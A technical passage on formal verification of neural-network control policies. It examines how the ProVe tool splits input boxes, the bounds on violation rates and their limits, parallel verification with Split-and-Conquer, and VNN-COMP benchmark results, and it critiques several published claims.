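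Some rules forbid several actions at once. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, studied a small boat that monitors water quality. One version of its policy chooses among seven steering actions. When there is an obstacle close on the left, the boat must go straight or turn right, which forbids the three left turns. For a set $F$ of forbidden actions and a set $A$ of allowed ones, the tests become

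$$\text{proved:}\quad \max_{f\in F}u_f<\max_{j\in A}l_j,\qquad \text{violated:}\quad \max_{f\in F}l_f>\max_{j\in A}u_j .$$

Marchesini and colleagues' formula for this rule places the three left-turn scores below the four other scores. If that means every left turn must score below every other action, the formula is too strict, because a policy that correctly goes straight could still break it by scoring a hard right turn lowest of all. Their formula for obstacles on both sides is too loose. The written rule is to go straight, but the formula also allows weak turns. A verdict applies to the formula, so these differences affect what the results mean.

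Another version of the boat's policy sets the power of the left and right motors directly. The left-obstacle rule then requires the left motor's power to exceed the right's by more than a constant $k$, enough to turn the boat away. A difference neuron checks this rule too, with a threshold of $k$ instead of zero.

### ProVe's loop

ProVe keeps a list of sub-boxes that have no verdict yet. The list starts with the property's whole box, and each round has the same steps:

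1. Cut every sub-box on the list in two along one input.
2. Calculate bounds on the scores for each new sub-box.
3. Test the bounds, which gives proved, violated or undecided.
4. Remove the proved and violated sub-boxes from the list, and add the volume of the violated ones to a running total.
5. If any sub-boxes remain, start again with those.

ProVe first splits the input box before it calculates any bounds. It therefore never tests the whole box, which would rarely get a verdict for a broad behavioural rule anyway. At the end, it returns the violated sub-boxes and their share of the original volume.

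The loop can safely remove a decided sub-box. As the previous section explained, shrinking an input box never widens its output intervals, so every piece of a proved sub-box would also be proved. Later rounds therefore check only the undecided sub-boxes. Each check is independent of the others, so a graphics processor can run many at once.

ProVe can use other tools for the calculation in step 2, such as Neurify, which computes tighter linear bounds (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Tighter bounds reduce the number of cuts but leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

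### The toy network, round by round

The toy network from the previous section has the scores $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The rule is that $a$ never exceeds $b$. It fails exactly where $x_1>2x_2$, a triangle that covers a quarter of the box.

The table gives the results for plain interval bounds when each round halves the range of both inputs, splitting every cell into four. A tie satisfies the rule being checked, so a cell also counts as proved when the upper bound on $a$ equals the lower bound on $b$. The counts cover the full grid, including pieces of cells that already had a verdict.

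| Round | Cells | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Undecided share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 64 | 40 | 6 | 18 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 256 | 176 | 42 | 38 | 14.8% |
| True split | | 75% | 25% | | 0% |

The cell proved in round 1 is $[0,0.5]\times[0.5,1]$, where $a$ lies in $[0,0.5]$ and $b$ in $[0.5,1.5]$. Violations take longer to establish. One of the first violated cells, found in round 3, is $[0.5,0.625]\times[0,0.125]$, where $a$ is at least 0.875 and $b$ is at most 0.75.

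After round 4, we know the rule holds on at least 68.75 per cent of the box and fails on at least 16.4 per cent. This takes 121 bound calculations if we split only undecided cells, and 256 if we check the finest grid directly.

Overestimation accounts for 15 of the 38 undecided cells. Symbolic bounds, which are exact for $b-a$ here, would leave the other 23 undecided. The line $x_1=2x_2$ passes through 16 of these. The other seven lie on the failing side and touch the line at one corner, where the scores tie, so the rule holds only at that point.

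### Tighter bounds or separate verdicts

ReluVal and Neurify had already used splitting, mainly to tighten the output bounds of the original box. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, the ReluVal paper, gives an example in which a steering angle must not exceed 20. The inputs are the distance to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach, between 1 and 5. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the steering angle to $[0,22]$, which is too wide to prove the rule. Splitting the input box once gives two output ranges that together span $[2,20]$, which proves it.

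Marchesini and colleagues explain that Neurify combines the output ranges of the pieces into a better range for the whole box, while their own method checks the property on each piece separately. For a fixed limit such as 20, both approaches give the same answer, because the combined range stays within the limit exactly when every piece's range does. For a ranking, the answers can differ. In the example with $2h$ and $3h$, the combined ranges stay $[2,4]$ and $[3,6]$ however many cuts we make, but three pieces are enough to verify the ranking when we check each one separately.

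This overstates the contrast, because ReluVal also checks its sub-boxes independently, in separate threads, and it proved the ACAS Xu properties that concern which advisory scores lowest. It can also list the sub-boxes where a property holds and those where it fails.

ProVe has a stricter standard for failure than ReluVal. It labels a sub-box violated only when its bounds show that every point in the sub-box breaks the property, so it can add up the volumes of the violated sub-boxes. ReluVal tests a sample point in each undecided sub-box, by default the midpoint, and labels the sub-box insecure if that point breaks the property, even though most of the sub-box may be safe. It then stops working on that sub-box by default, but users can have it continue splitting to find the safe parts.

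This stricter standard is a slow way to determine whether the rule holds. When the toy network's input box is divided into four cells, the midpoint of the lower right cell is $(0.75,0.25)$. There $a=1.25$ and $b=1$, so a single evaluation refutes the rule in round 1. ProVe's test finds no violated cell until round 3. A verifier can easily use both tests, sampling first for a quick refutation and then bounding to measure how much of the box fails.

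### Which input to cut

Each cut divides only one input's interval, so the verifier has to choose which input to split. A poor choice wastes computation. For example, halving the interval of an input the network ignores doubles the number of sub-boxes without tightening any bounds.

ReluVal chooses which input to cut by estimating how much each one can change the output. It works backwards through the network to find a range for the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. It then multiplies the gradient's largest possible size by the width of the input's interval and cuts the input with the highest result. The gradient's range can also make some cuts unnecessary. If the gradient for an input never changes sign in the sub-box, the output's highest and lowest values occur at the ends of that input's interval, so ReluVal checks only the two ends.

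In the 2020 experiments, Corsi and colleagues randomly chose which input to split. They also tried splitting the biggest area first, but reported no significant improvement over random choice.

The thesis reports a different result. Corsi compared random choice with two fixed rules on a version of CartPole whose only inputs were the pole's angle and velocity. "Biggest-first" cuts the widest interval. "Best-first" cuts the input with the greatest influence, estimated from the sizes of its first-layer weights. Biggest-first did best. It removed a substantial number of sub-boxes at iteration 13, and the other two methods needed about six more iterations to reach a similar point. Six more iterations can matter a lot because each one can double the length of the list.

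Corsi also reports that biggest-first saved over 90 per cent of the memory after 21 iterations, but the baseline was a worst case in which no sub-box gets a verdict before the maximum depth, not random choice. The test covers only one property of one small task, so it doesn't overturn the 2020 finding, which came from a method that estimated its bounds by sampling. Biggest-first is still a sensible default because it takes almost no computation and can't leave an input unsplit forever.

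Which input to cut sometimes matters little, as in the toy network. On the undecided cell $[0.5,1]\times[0.5,1]$, the difference $b-a$ equals $2x_2-x_1$. Its gradient is larger for $x_2$, so ReluVal's method would cut $x_2$. The first-layer weights add up to 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, so best-first would cut $x_1$. With plain intervals, either cut proves one half of the cell and leaves the other undecided.

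### Ties and the precision floor

More rounds shrink the undecided part of the toy box but never eliminate it. The two scores are equal along the line $x_1=2x_2$, and the rule holds on one side of the line and fails on the other. Any cell that the line crosses contains both kinds of input, so even perfect bounds can't give it a single verdict. Cutting such a cell leaves at least one new cell that the line crosses.

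From round 1 onwards, a grid with $n$ cells along each side has $\tfrac52 n-2$ undecided cells. Their number roughly doubles each round, while the area they cover roughly halves. After eight rounds, 638 of the 65,536 cells are undecided, and they cover just under 1 per cent of the box.

A line that isn't slanted can cause the same problem. If a policy switched actions at exactly $x_1=1/3$, repeated halving of $[0,1]$ would never cut there, so some sub-box would always contain the switch.

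Ties cause more trouble under a strict rule, which requires the forbidden action to score strictly lower. If a sub-box contains even one tied point, both score ranges include the tied value, so the sub-box can never be proved. If two scores pass through ReLU and are both zero over a whole region, all of that region can remain undecided. The machine's action there depends on how its software breaks ties, commonly by taking the first of the equal scores, and the property should account for this.

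The loop therefore needs a precision floor, written $\varepsilon$, which is the sub-box size below which splitting stops. If the inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, seven halvings bring a side down to 0.0078, below the floor. Corsi and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the precision of the laser sensor in their navigation task. For the robot arm, they set it to 2 degrees, the angle a joint turns in one step.

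A sub-box still undecided at the floor may be entirely safe, entirely unsafe or mixed. If any remain, we can't call the property proved on the whole box, even if ProVe has found no violated sub-box. The true violation rate is at least the violated share and at most the violated and undecided shares combined. For the toy network after four rounds, the rate is between 16.4 and 31.3 per cent.

A report of the results should state how undecided sub-boxes are counted. The ProVe paper defines the violation rate using only inputs whose computed outputs all break the property, which excludes the undecided ones. In the 2024 paper, Corsi and colleagues describe ProVe as overestimating the unsafe region. The overestimate is guaranteed only if undecided sub-boxes count as unsafe.

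Testing individual points in the undecided sub-boxes may find a failure but can't prove the sub-boxes safe. An exact solver such as Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can determine whether a sub-box contains any failing input. Corsi and colleagues mention a version of ProVe built on Marabou that is complete, meaning it always reaches an answer when one exists. If a sub-box contains both safe and unsafe points, measuring its unsafe share still takes further splitting.

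Corsi calls basic ProVe sound but not complete, and gives two conditions under which it becomes complete. The first is that the network uses only ReLU and the verifier separates the cases in which each neuron is on or off. Within each case the scores are linear, so a flat boundary separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. The second is that $\varepsilon$ is coarse enough for ProVe to explore the entire tree of sub-boxes. Corsi describes the result as "discretized but complete".

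### The gap between the halves

ProVe makes its cuts by matrix multiplication. Each row of a matrix lists the ends of a sub-box's intervals, and multiplying it by a splitting matrix produces both halves at once. If we multiply out the splitting matrix that Corsi and colleagues print in the ProVe paper, an interval $[a,b]$ becomes

$$\big[a,\;0.5a+(0.5-\varepsilon)b\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\big[0.5a+(0.5+\varepsilon)b,\;b\big].$$

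With $\varepsilon=0$, the pieces would meet at the midpoint. With a positive $\varepsilon$ and a positive $b$, they leave a gap of width $2\varepsilon b$ that ProVe never checks. If the box has several inputs, the gap spans the full range of every other input. If $b$ is negative, the pieces overlap, which doesn't invalidate a proof but counts some volume twice.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, one cut splits the interval $[0,1]$ into $[0,0.49]$ and $[0.51,1]$ and removes 2 per cent of it. If no piece gets a verdict, the eight pieces left after three rounds cover only 90 per cent of the original. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes each removed strip thinner but allows more cuts. Cutting a piece of width $w$ removes a share $2\varepsilon b/w$ of it, so pieces just above the floor lose the largest share.

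The strip can hide a real failure. Suppose a policy with one input $x$ in $[0,1]$ gives the allowed action a constant score of 0.5 and the forbidden action the score

$$y_0=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(100x-50)-\mathrm{ReLU}(50-100x)\big).$$

This score is a narrow spike that reaches 1 at $x=0.5$, so the policy chooses the forbidden action whenever $x$ is between 0.495 and 0.505. On $[0,0.49]$ and $[0.51,1]$, plain interval arithmetic gives exactly 0 for $y_0$. With the printed matrix and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ProVe would therefore prove the property on both pieces after its first cut and report a violation rate of zero.

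Corsi's thesis reprints the same matrix, but the accompanying proof describes a different procedure, in which ProVe rounds the ordinary midpoint to a multiple of $\varepsilon$, down for one half and up for the other. The proof's example is $[0,0.1]$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Rounding the midpoint 0.05 up for both halves would give $[0,0.1]$ and $[0.1,0.1]$. The first is the original interval, so the splitting would never end. Rounding in opposite directions gives the single points 0 and 0.1. No multiple of $\varepsilon$ lies between them, so the procedure covers every value on the grid, which is the claim being proved.

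The printed matrix doesn't achieve even this. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it splits $[0,1]$ into $[0,0.4]$ and $[0.6,1]$, leaving the grid value 0.5 in neither piece. The rounding procedure would keep 0.5 in both halves, because the midpoint is already on the grid. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since the released program could follow the proof or cut at the exact midpoint. Anyone relying on a ProVe result should check how the code splits intervals.

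For continuous inputs, the rounding procedure isn't sound either. If we move the spike in the example to $x=0.505$ and make it half as wide, the policy fails between 0.5025 and 0.5075. Both 0.50 and 0.51 are safe, so checking every two-decimal value would miss the failure.

For a sensor with finite resolution, checking the grid can be enough, provided that every input reaches the network in steps of $\varepsilon$, with no averaging or filtering beforehand that produces values in between. A sensor's stated precision doesn't guarantee this, because precision usually describes how much repeated measurements vary, and a sensor can report its readings in finer steps than that. The navigation network that Corsi and colleagues tested also has a twelfth input for the direction of the target, which doesn't come from the laser sensor.

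In one of their 2024 experiments, Corsi and colleagues added continuous noise to an agent's position on a grid to make the input space continuous. A guarantee limited to grid values would cover almost none of the positions that agent can receive.

The repair is to cut at $(a+b)/2$ and use that number as the end of one half and the start of the other, so the two halves always make up the original box. The 2020 paper and ReluVal both do this. If the loop stops at the floor and records what is left as undecided, it still finishes in a finite number of steps, and every proved sub-box is covered in full. Rounding the midpoint leaves no gap as long as both halves use the same stored number.

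The bounds for each half still need outward rounding. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which several leading verifiers gave unsound results because they did not account for rounding errors. It proposes a solver, JET, that combines properly rounded intervals with a search on a graphics processor.

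## Checking the pieces in parallel

To check a sub-box, a verifier needs only the network's weights, the property and the endpoints of the sub-box's intervals, so it can check the sub-boxes in any order, in large batches or on separate machines. If a machine crashes, only that machine's sub-boxes need checking again.

Adding up the results is simple too. If every cut halves a sub-box exactly, a piece produced by $k$ cuts has $1/2^k$ of the original volume. The violated share is then

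$$\sum_k \frac{v_k}{2^k},$$

where $v_k$ is the number of pieces that got the verdict *violated* after $k$ cuts. In the toy network, each round made two cuts. Six pieces failed after six cuts and another 18 after eight, which gives $6/64+18/256$, or 16.4 per cent. Each machine only has to send back its counts.

The rounds still have to run in order, because the result of checking a sub-box determines whether the verifier cuts it. The toy network took one check for the whole box and then 4, 12, 32 and 72 checks in the four rounds. A processor that could do 72 checks at once would finish in five steps instead of 121. One that could do 256 at once could skip straight to the finest grid and finish in one step, though it would do about twice as many checks in total.

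### One row for each sub-box

The matrix that ProVe multiplies by a splitting matrix has one row per sub-box and two columns per input. With $m$ sub-boxes and $n$ inputs, it is therefore $m\times 2n$. For a single input with interval $[a,b]$, the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}a & b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\[2pt]0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a&\tfrac{a+b}{2}&\tfrac{a+b}{2}&b\end{pmatrix}.$$

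This version cuts at the exact midpoint, which avoids the gap left by the printed matrix. For $n$ inputs, the splitting matrix consists of two identity matrices side by side, altered only in the columns that produce the midpoint. The product has $m$ rows and $4n$ columns, and each row contains both halves of a sub-box.

The toy network's whole box is the row $(0,1,0,1)$. Cutting it along $x_1$ gives

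$$(0,\;0.5,\;0,\;1,\;0.5,\;1,\;0,\;1).$$

ProVe then reshapes the result into a matrix with $2m$ rows and $2n$ columns, which here gives the rows $(0,0.5,0,1)$ and $(0.5,1,0,1)$. Reshaping moves no data, because the numbers are already in the right order in memory.

The bounds come from the layer step described earlier, applied to all sub-boxes together. If $L$ and $U$ contain the lower and upper bounds, with one row per sub-box, then

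$$L'=L\max(W,0)^{\top}+U\min(W,0)^{\top}+c,$$

$$U'=U\max(W,0)^{\top}+L\min(W,0)^{\top}+c,$$

with the biases $c$ added to every row. Four matrix products per layer therefore handle the whole batch, and graphics processors are very fast at large matrix products. ProVe then tests the scores and continues its loop.

Splitting takes little of the running time. For a network with five inputs, the matrix product uses 200 multiplications per sub-box to find a single midpoint, while bounding the outputs of an ACAS Xu network takes about 26,000. A program could just as well compute the midpoint directly. A splitting matrix also cuts every row along the same input, so ReluVal's method of choosing the best input for each sub-box would require grouping the rows by input and using a different matrix for each group.

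### Memory, loading and uneven depth

Graphics memory limits the size of a batch. With 32-bit numbers, an ACAS Xu sub-box takes 40 bytes, and the bounds for two neighbouring layers of 50 neurons take another 800. A card with 8 GB could process more than nine million sub-boxes at once, but if every sub-box stayed undecided, ProVe's list would exceed that number in 24 rounds. Corsi and colleagues therefore load the sub-boxes in subsets.

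The full list must still fit in the computer's main memory. Since the pieces can be checked in any order, a verifier can keep the list short by always working on the newest pieces first. The number of waiting pieces then grows at most in proportion to the batch size times the depth of splitting, instead of doubling every round. However, batches are sometimes smaller, and if the run stops early, the results cover the box less evenly.

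Loading the data also takes time. Corsi and colleagues say this is why ProVe does poorly on easy properties, where loading can take longer than the arithmetic.

Dividing the box among several processors can give them unequal work, because some regions need much deeper splitting than others. If each quarter of the toy box goes to its own processor, reaching the same depth as before takes 57 checks in the lower right quarter, 49 in the lower left, 13 in the upper right and one in the upper left. The whole job then takes as long as 57 checks, whereas dividing the 120 checks evenly would take as long as 30. ProVe avoids this by pooling all undecided sub-boxes after each round. Each sub-box in the pool takes the same amount of arithmetic, so the work can be divided evenly regardless of which part of the box the sub-boxes came from.

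### How much faster was ProVe?

Corsi and colleagues compared ProVe with Neurify on 15 ACAS Xu properties, using a computer with an eight-core processor and an Nvidia 2070 graphics card. They measured the speedup as Neurify's time divided by ProVe's.

| Property | Neurify (s) | ProVe (s) | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,037.37 | 345.12 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 19,352.12 | 339.72 | 56.08 |
| 3 | 1,359.89 | 159.22 | 8.54 |
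| 4 | 113.62 | 132.31 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 22.07 | 5.16 | 4.27 |
| 6 | 4.91 | 11.50 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 1,278.70 | 64.84 | 19.72 |
| 8 | 412.29 | 11.21 | 36.78 |
| 9 | 643.80 | 42.97 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 60.01 | 10.08 | 5.95 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 5.79 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 8.82 | 8.86 | 0.99 |
| 13 | 34.76 | 10.34 | 3.36 |
| 14 | 23.74 | 8.09 | 2.93 |
| 15 | 1,136.55 | 8.22 | 16.61 |
| Total | 25,526.52 | 1,163.43 | 21.94 |

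Neurify's total time is 21.9 times ProVe's, but property 2 accounts for 76 per cent of Neurify's time. Without that property, the ratio is about 7.5. The mean of the 15 reported gains is 11.6 and the median is 4.27. ProVe was slower than Neurify on properties 4, 6, 11 and 12, though by only 0.04 seconds on property 12. ProVe never took less than five seconds, which fits the explanation about loading.

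The table also contains mistakes. For property 15, the two times give a gain of 138, but the table prints 16.61. That gain would fit a Neurify time of 136.55 seconds, so the printed time may have an extra digit. But the paper's text lists property 15 among the most demanding, which supports the longer time. If the longer time is correct, the mean gain rises to nearly 20 and the median stays the same. Neurify's column doesn't add up to the printed total with either time, although the overall ratio stays between 21 and 22.

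These results compare two whole systems, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from ProVe's method and how much from the graphics card. Neurify ran on the ordinary processor, and the paper doesn't state how many of the eight cores it used. Separating the two effects would require running ProVe without the graphics card or computing Neurify's tighter bounds with it. Neurify's developers, Wang and colleagues, reported 459 seconds for property 1, less than half the time in this table. If both figures cover the same networks, ProVe's gain on that property falls from a factor of 3.0 to 1.3.

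Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because the same two machines gave a gain of 3 on one property and 56 on another. Property 2 is the rule from *Reluplex* that failed on 35 networks, and Neurify has a known weakness with false rules because it looks for failures by testing random points in its sub-boxes, so its speed depends partly on luck.

In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) timed Neurify on the first four ACAS Xu properties, with eight cores and a limit of one hour per case. It averaged 11 seconds on the cases it proved and 107 seconds on those it refuted. It left eight of the 180 cases unfinished, and the property was false in six of these. A few such cases could account for most of the 19,352 seconds.

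The amount of work may also differ, because a run that stops with undecided pieces has done less than one that reaches a definite answer. ProVe stops splitting at its precision floor, and the table includes neither the floor nor the share of the box left undecided.

### Split-and-Conquer

Wu and colleagues parallelised an exact solver instead. Their algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, runs on Marabou. Some sub-boxes take the solver seconds and others hours, and nobody knows in advance which are which. The algorithm therefore uses time limits:

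1. Divide the problem into as many parts as there are processors, and put them in a queue.
2. Give each free processor the next part, with a time limit.
3. If the solver finds a failing input, stop everything and report that the property is false.
4. If the solver proves the part safe, discard it.
5. If time runs out, divide the part into four, multiply the limit by 1.5 and put the new parts in the queue.

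If the queue becomes empty, the property holds. Because the time limit keeps growing, a part that needs a long run eventually gets one. An exact solver also needs no precision floor to give a yes-or-no answer, since it can settle a part that contains both safe and unsafe inputs.

A run that times out produces no verdict. Wu and colleagues prove that fewer than a quarter of the runs can time out when the property holds and the initial division has at least four parts. If it has exactly four, we can count the original problem as a run that timed out. Each of the $t$ timed-out runs then leads to four new ones, so the total number of runs is $n=4t+1$ and $t/n$ is below $1/4$. The share of time spent on timed-out runs can be larger, because they use their whole limit while others may finish early.

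How the algorithm divides a part matters as much as the number of processors. Wu and colleagues compare a division whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160. The total is 310 seconds either way, but two processors finish the first in 300 seconds and the second in 160.

On ACAS Xu, ordinary Marabou on one core settled 141 of the 180 cases within an hour each. Split-and-Conquer, Marabou's parallel mode, which splits the inputs and here used eight cores, settled 175. When the property was false, the single-core version found 40 failures in 17,224 seconds, and the parallel version found 45 in 4,884 seconds. That is at least 3.5 times faster, although the parallel version also had eight times as much memory. Neurify settled 172 cases in about a tenth of the time Split-and-Conquer took for its 175, so the advantage of Marabou, the exact solver, was in the few hardest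 cases.

Splitting the inputs worked badly for networks that process images. On 200 cases with aircraft taxiing images, the eight-core version solved 144, while ordinary Marabou solved 175 on one core. On 300 cases with handwritten digits, the eight-core version solved 97 and ordinary Marabou solved 151. These networks have between 128 and 2,048 inputs, so halving the range of one pixel hardly simplifies the problem.

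Split-and-Conquer can instead divide a part into the inputs that switch a given ReLU on and those that switch it off. This settled 181 of the taxiing cases and 203 of the digit cases. On ACAS Xu it settled 170, slightly fewer than splitting the inputs did.

Wu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a cloud service with up to 1,000 workers. They used five of the hardest ACAS Xu cases in which the property holds, which took up to two hours each on four cores. The running time fell steadily up to more than 100 workers, then levelled off at a few minutes. This suggests that distributing the pieces adds little overhead, even between separate machines, though five cases are a small sample.

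ProVe's checks are short and all follow the same steps, so they run well on graphics processors. Marabou's searches differ from one part to the next, so they run better on many independent processors.

### Are tighter bounds hard to parallelise?

Separate threads can work on separate input regions whatever method computes the bounds. Wu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that both ReluVal and Neurify ran in parallel for this reason. Corsi and colleagues' claim that symbolic and linear-relaxation methods are hard to run in parallel was therefore already doubtful in 2021.

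The claim is more plausible for graphics processors, because the lines that replace a ReLU depend on the neuron's range, which differs between sub-boxes. But the weights are the same for all of them. CROWN's backward pass keeps a table of coefficients $\Lambda_s$ for each sub-box $s$. To move back one layer, it multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the appropriate line and then multiplies the table by the layer's weights. If $S_s$ contains the slopes and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, a program can stack all the tables and compute

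$$\begin{pmatrix}\Lambda_1\odot S_1\\ \vdots\\ \Lambda_m\odot S_m\end{pmatrix}W$$

as one large matrix product. It handles the constants in the lines separately in the same way.

Tighter bounds take more work to compute, but they can reduce the total work by making some cuts unnecessary. For a network of the ACAS Xu shape, running a separate backward pass for every hidden layer takes roughly 100 times as many multiplications as plain intervals. But if no sub-box is settled early, six more rounds of cuts turn one sub-box into 126 further ones to check.

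Current tools batch these calculations. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest in which the organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits either the inputs or the neurons. That year its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a sub-box already proved safe. They report that it more than halved the running time on one group of control problems. CORA, which placed fourth, works in batches with zonotopes, shapes that preserve some of the dependence between neurons.

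PyRAT took third place without a graphics processor, but by the following year it had switched to a machine that had one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools again combine linear bounds, splitting and graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second.

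The 2026 contest included 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all of them, proving 139 and finding failures in the other 47. The benchmark is small enough that nnenum also proved all 139 on a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics card.

Two weaker entries help to separate the effect of tighter bounds from that of splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, uses linear bounds with optimised slopes but never splits the box, and it proved 54 of the 139. Agate uses plain intervals and splits the inputs, which makes it the entry most similar to ProVe, and it proved 85. Splitting alone proved more than tighter bounds alone, but the tools that used both proved far more than either.

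However, Agate's result isn't a fair measure of what plain intervals can do. Agate was an early version by a single developer, and it did not use the graphics processor for very small models, which may include ACAS Xu. A programming error made its counterexamples invalid, so it lost all its points, but the error doesn't affect the count of proofs. A carefully tuned version of ProVe might do better, though it would have to prove another 54 cases to catch up.

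Running on a graphics processor can weaken the guarantee. PyRAT's developers claim protection against rounding errors only when it runs on an ordinary processor. Changing the batch size can also change the order in which numbers are added, so without outward rounding, a borderline sub-box could get one verdict in a large batch and another on its own. Ladner and colleagues can check a reported failure by running the network on the input that supposedly causes it, but they have no equally simple way to check a proof. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can verify.

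Marzari and colleagues explain that these tools can check policies directly, because the standard input format can express a rule about which action scores highest. But α,β-CROWN doesn't report the violation rate. Splitting by neurons also makes the rate harder to calculate, because the pieces have slanted sides and their volumes aren't simply the product of their interval widths. A program that calculates the rate can still use the tighter bounds in place of ProVe's plain intervals, as long as it splits only the inputs.

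## How large a share of the inputs breaks the rule

Let $B$ be a property's box and $V$ the set of inputs in it at which the policy breaks the rule. The violation rate is the share of the box's volume that $V$ takes up:

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(V)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}.$$

The safe rate is $1-r$. The volume of a box is the product of its interval widths. If a property fixes an input at one value, that interval has zero width, so we leave the input out of the product. In the robot arm property from the first section, one joint is fixed at its limit, so the rate is a share of the volume of the box formed by the other eight inputs.

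A verifier doesn't know $V$, but it has a list of sub-boxes with verdicts. Neighbouring sub-boxes share only a face, which has no volume, so we can add up the sub-boxes with the same verdict without counting anything twice. Let $v$, $s$ and $u$ be the violated, proved and undecided shares. They add up to 1, and the limits on the violation rate given earlier become

$$v\;\le\;r\;\le\;v+u.$$

For the toy network at 256 cells, these limits are 16.4 and 31.3 per cent, and the true value is 25 per cent. The gap between the limits equals the undecided share, so more splitting narrows it. After eight rounds, the limits are 24.4 and 25.4 per cent.

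### Which end the papers report

The ProVe paper's definition leaves out undecided pieces, so it gives $v$, the lower end, which is at most the true share. Yet Corsi and colleagues call the result an overestimate of the probability that the property fails in operation. They make a similar claim about the unsafe region in their 2024 study of adversarial inputs, though there too they add up only the violating pieces.

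The lower end is most misleading when it is zero. In ProVe's pseudocode, a violation rate of 0 means the property holds on the whole input area, but this is true only if no part of that area remains undecided. After two rounds, the toy network's violated share was still zero, although the rule fails on a quarter of the box.

The safe rate has a similar problem. The ProVe paper defines it as the proved share $s$, but its training graphs plot the complement of the violation rate. If that means $1-v$, the graphs count undecided pieces as safe. For the toy network at 256 cells, $s$ is 68.75 per cent and $1-v$ is 83.6 per cent. Anyone deciding whether to use a policy needs $s$, because only that share is proved safe. The shares in the 2020 paper were computed from sampled bounds, so they are not guaranteed lower or upper bounds on the true share.

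### Is the violation rate a probability?

The ProVe paper claims that the violation rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Marchesini and colleagues repeat the claim for their boat, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) repeats it for a simulated surgical robot. The ProVe paper supports the claim with the CartPole plot described earlier, in which the violating inputs are ones the policy rarely encounters. The plot covers only one policy in one task, and the claim is false in general.

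Volume gives every part of the box equal weight, as if each reading came from a uniform random draw. A running machine meets some readings far more often than others. Suppose the toy network's first input is uniform but small values of the second are more common, with density $2(1-x_2)$. The rule fails where $x_1>2x_2$, so the probability of breaking it is

$$\int_0^{1/2}(1-2x_2)\cdot 2(1-x_2)\,dx_2=\frac{5}{12}\approx 41.7\%.$$

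If large values of $x_2$ are more common instead, with density $2x_2$, the probability is $1/12$, or 8.3 per cent. The violation rate is 25 per cent in both cases.

A correct bound has to include how often the policy visits the failing region. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the readings that the policy meets inside the box, and let $M$ be the largest ratio of $p$ to the uniform density anywhere in $V$. Then

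$$P(\text{rule broken}\mid x\in B)=\int_V p(x)\,dx\;\le\;M\,r\;\le\;M\,(v+u).$$

In the first toy example the density never exceeds 2, so the bound is 50 per cent, which is above 41.7 per cent. The violation rate alone is an upper bound if $M$ is at most 1, that is, if the policy visits no part of the failing region more often than uniform sampling would.

$M$ is hard to measure and can be very large. The ProVe navigation policy has 11 laser readings. If each one stayed in half of its range and was uniform there, $M$ could be $2^{11}=2{,}048$, and the bound would be uninformative unless the violation rate was below 0.05 per cent. In the vehicle example from the first section, a reading of 1 means that nothing is within a metre, so in open space many readings would be exactly 1. This single value has no volume but a high probability, so $M$ is infinite.

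The density also changes with the policy, because a policy's actions determine which readings come next. Marzari and colleagues list this shift as one difference between reinforcement learning and ordinary supervised learning. A policy with a lower violation rate than another can therefore still fail more often, if its actions lead it into the region where it breaks the rule.

Corsi and colleagues were more careful in their 2020 paper. They wrote that the rates do not measure the true probability of a violation, because the states in the box aren't equally likely, and that the rates usually represent "an upper or lower bound". Mazouni and colleagues describe the violation rate as a percentage of the input area, which is the safest reading.

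Some papers use "violation rate" to mean something else. *RECREG* (2026), which trains policies with a recovery mechanism, reports a violation rate of a few ten-thousandths beside the reward for the Atari game Seaquest. This appears to measure how often violations occur during play, so it can't be compared with a share of the input volume.

### Readings that cannot occur

A box has a separate interval for each input, so it includes every combination of values from those intervals, even combinations that no real situation produces. A proof is still valid, since a rule that holds everywhere in the box also holds for the combinations that can occur. But impossible combinations count toward the violation rate just as possible ones do.

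The surgical robot is an extreme case. Its policy receives the state of the gripper (open or closed), the three coordinates of the instrument's tip, the three coordinates of its current target, and the distance between tip and target. The six coordinates determine the distance, so the consistent inputs form a surface with no volume inside the seven-dimensional box. In principle, the violation rate could be 3 per cent whether the policy failed on all of the consistent inputs or on none of them.

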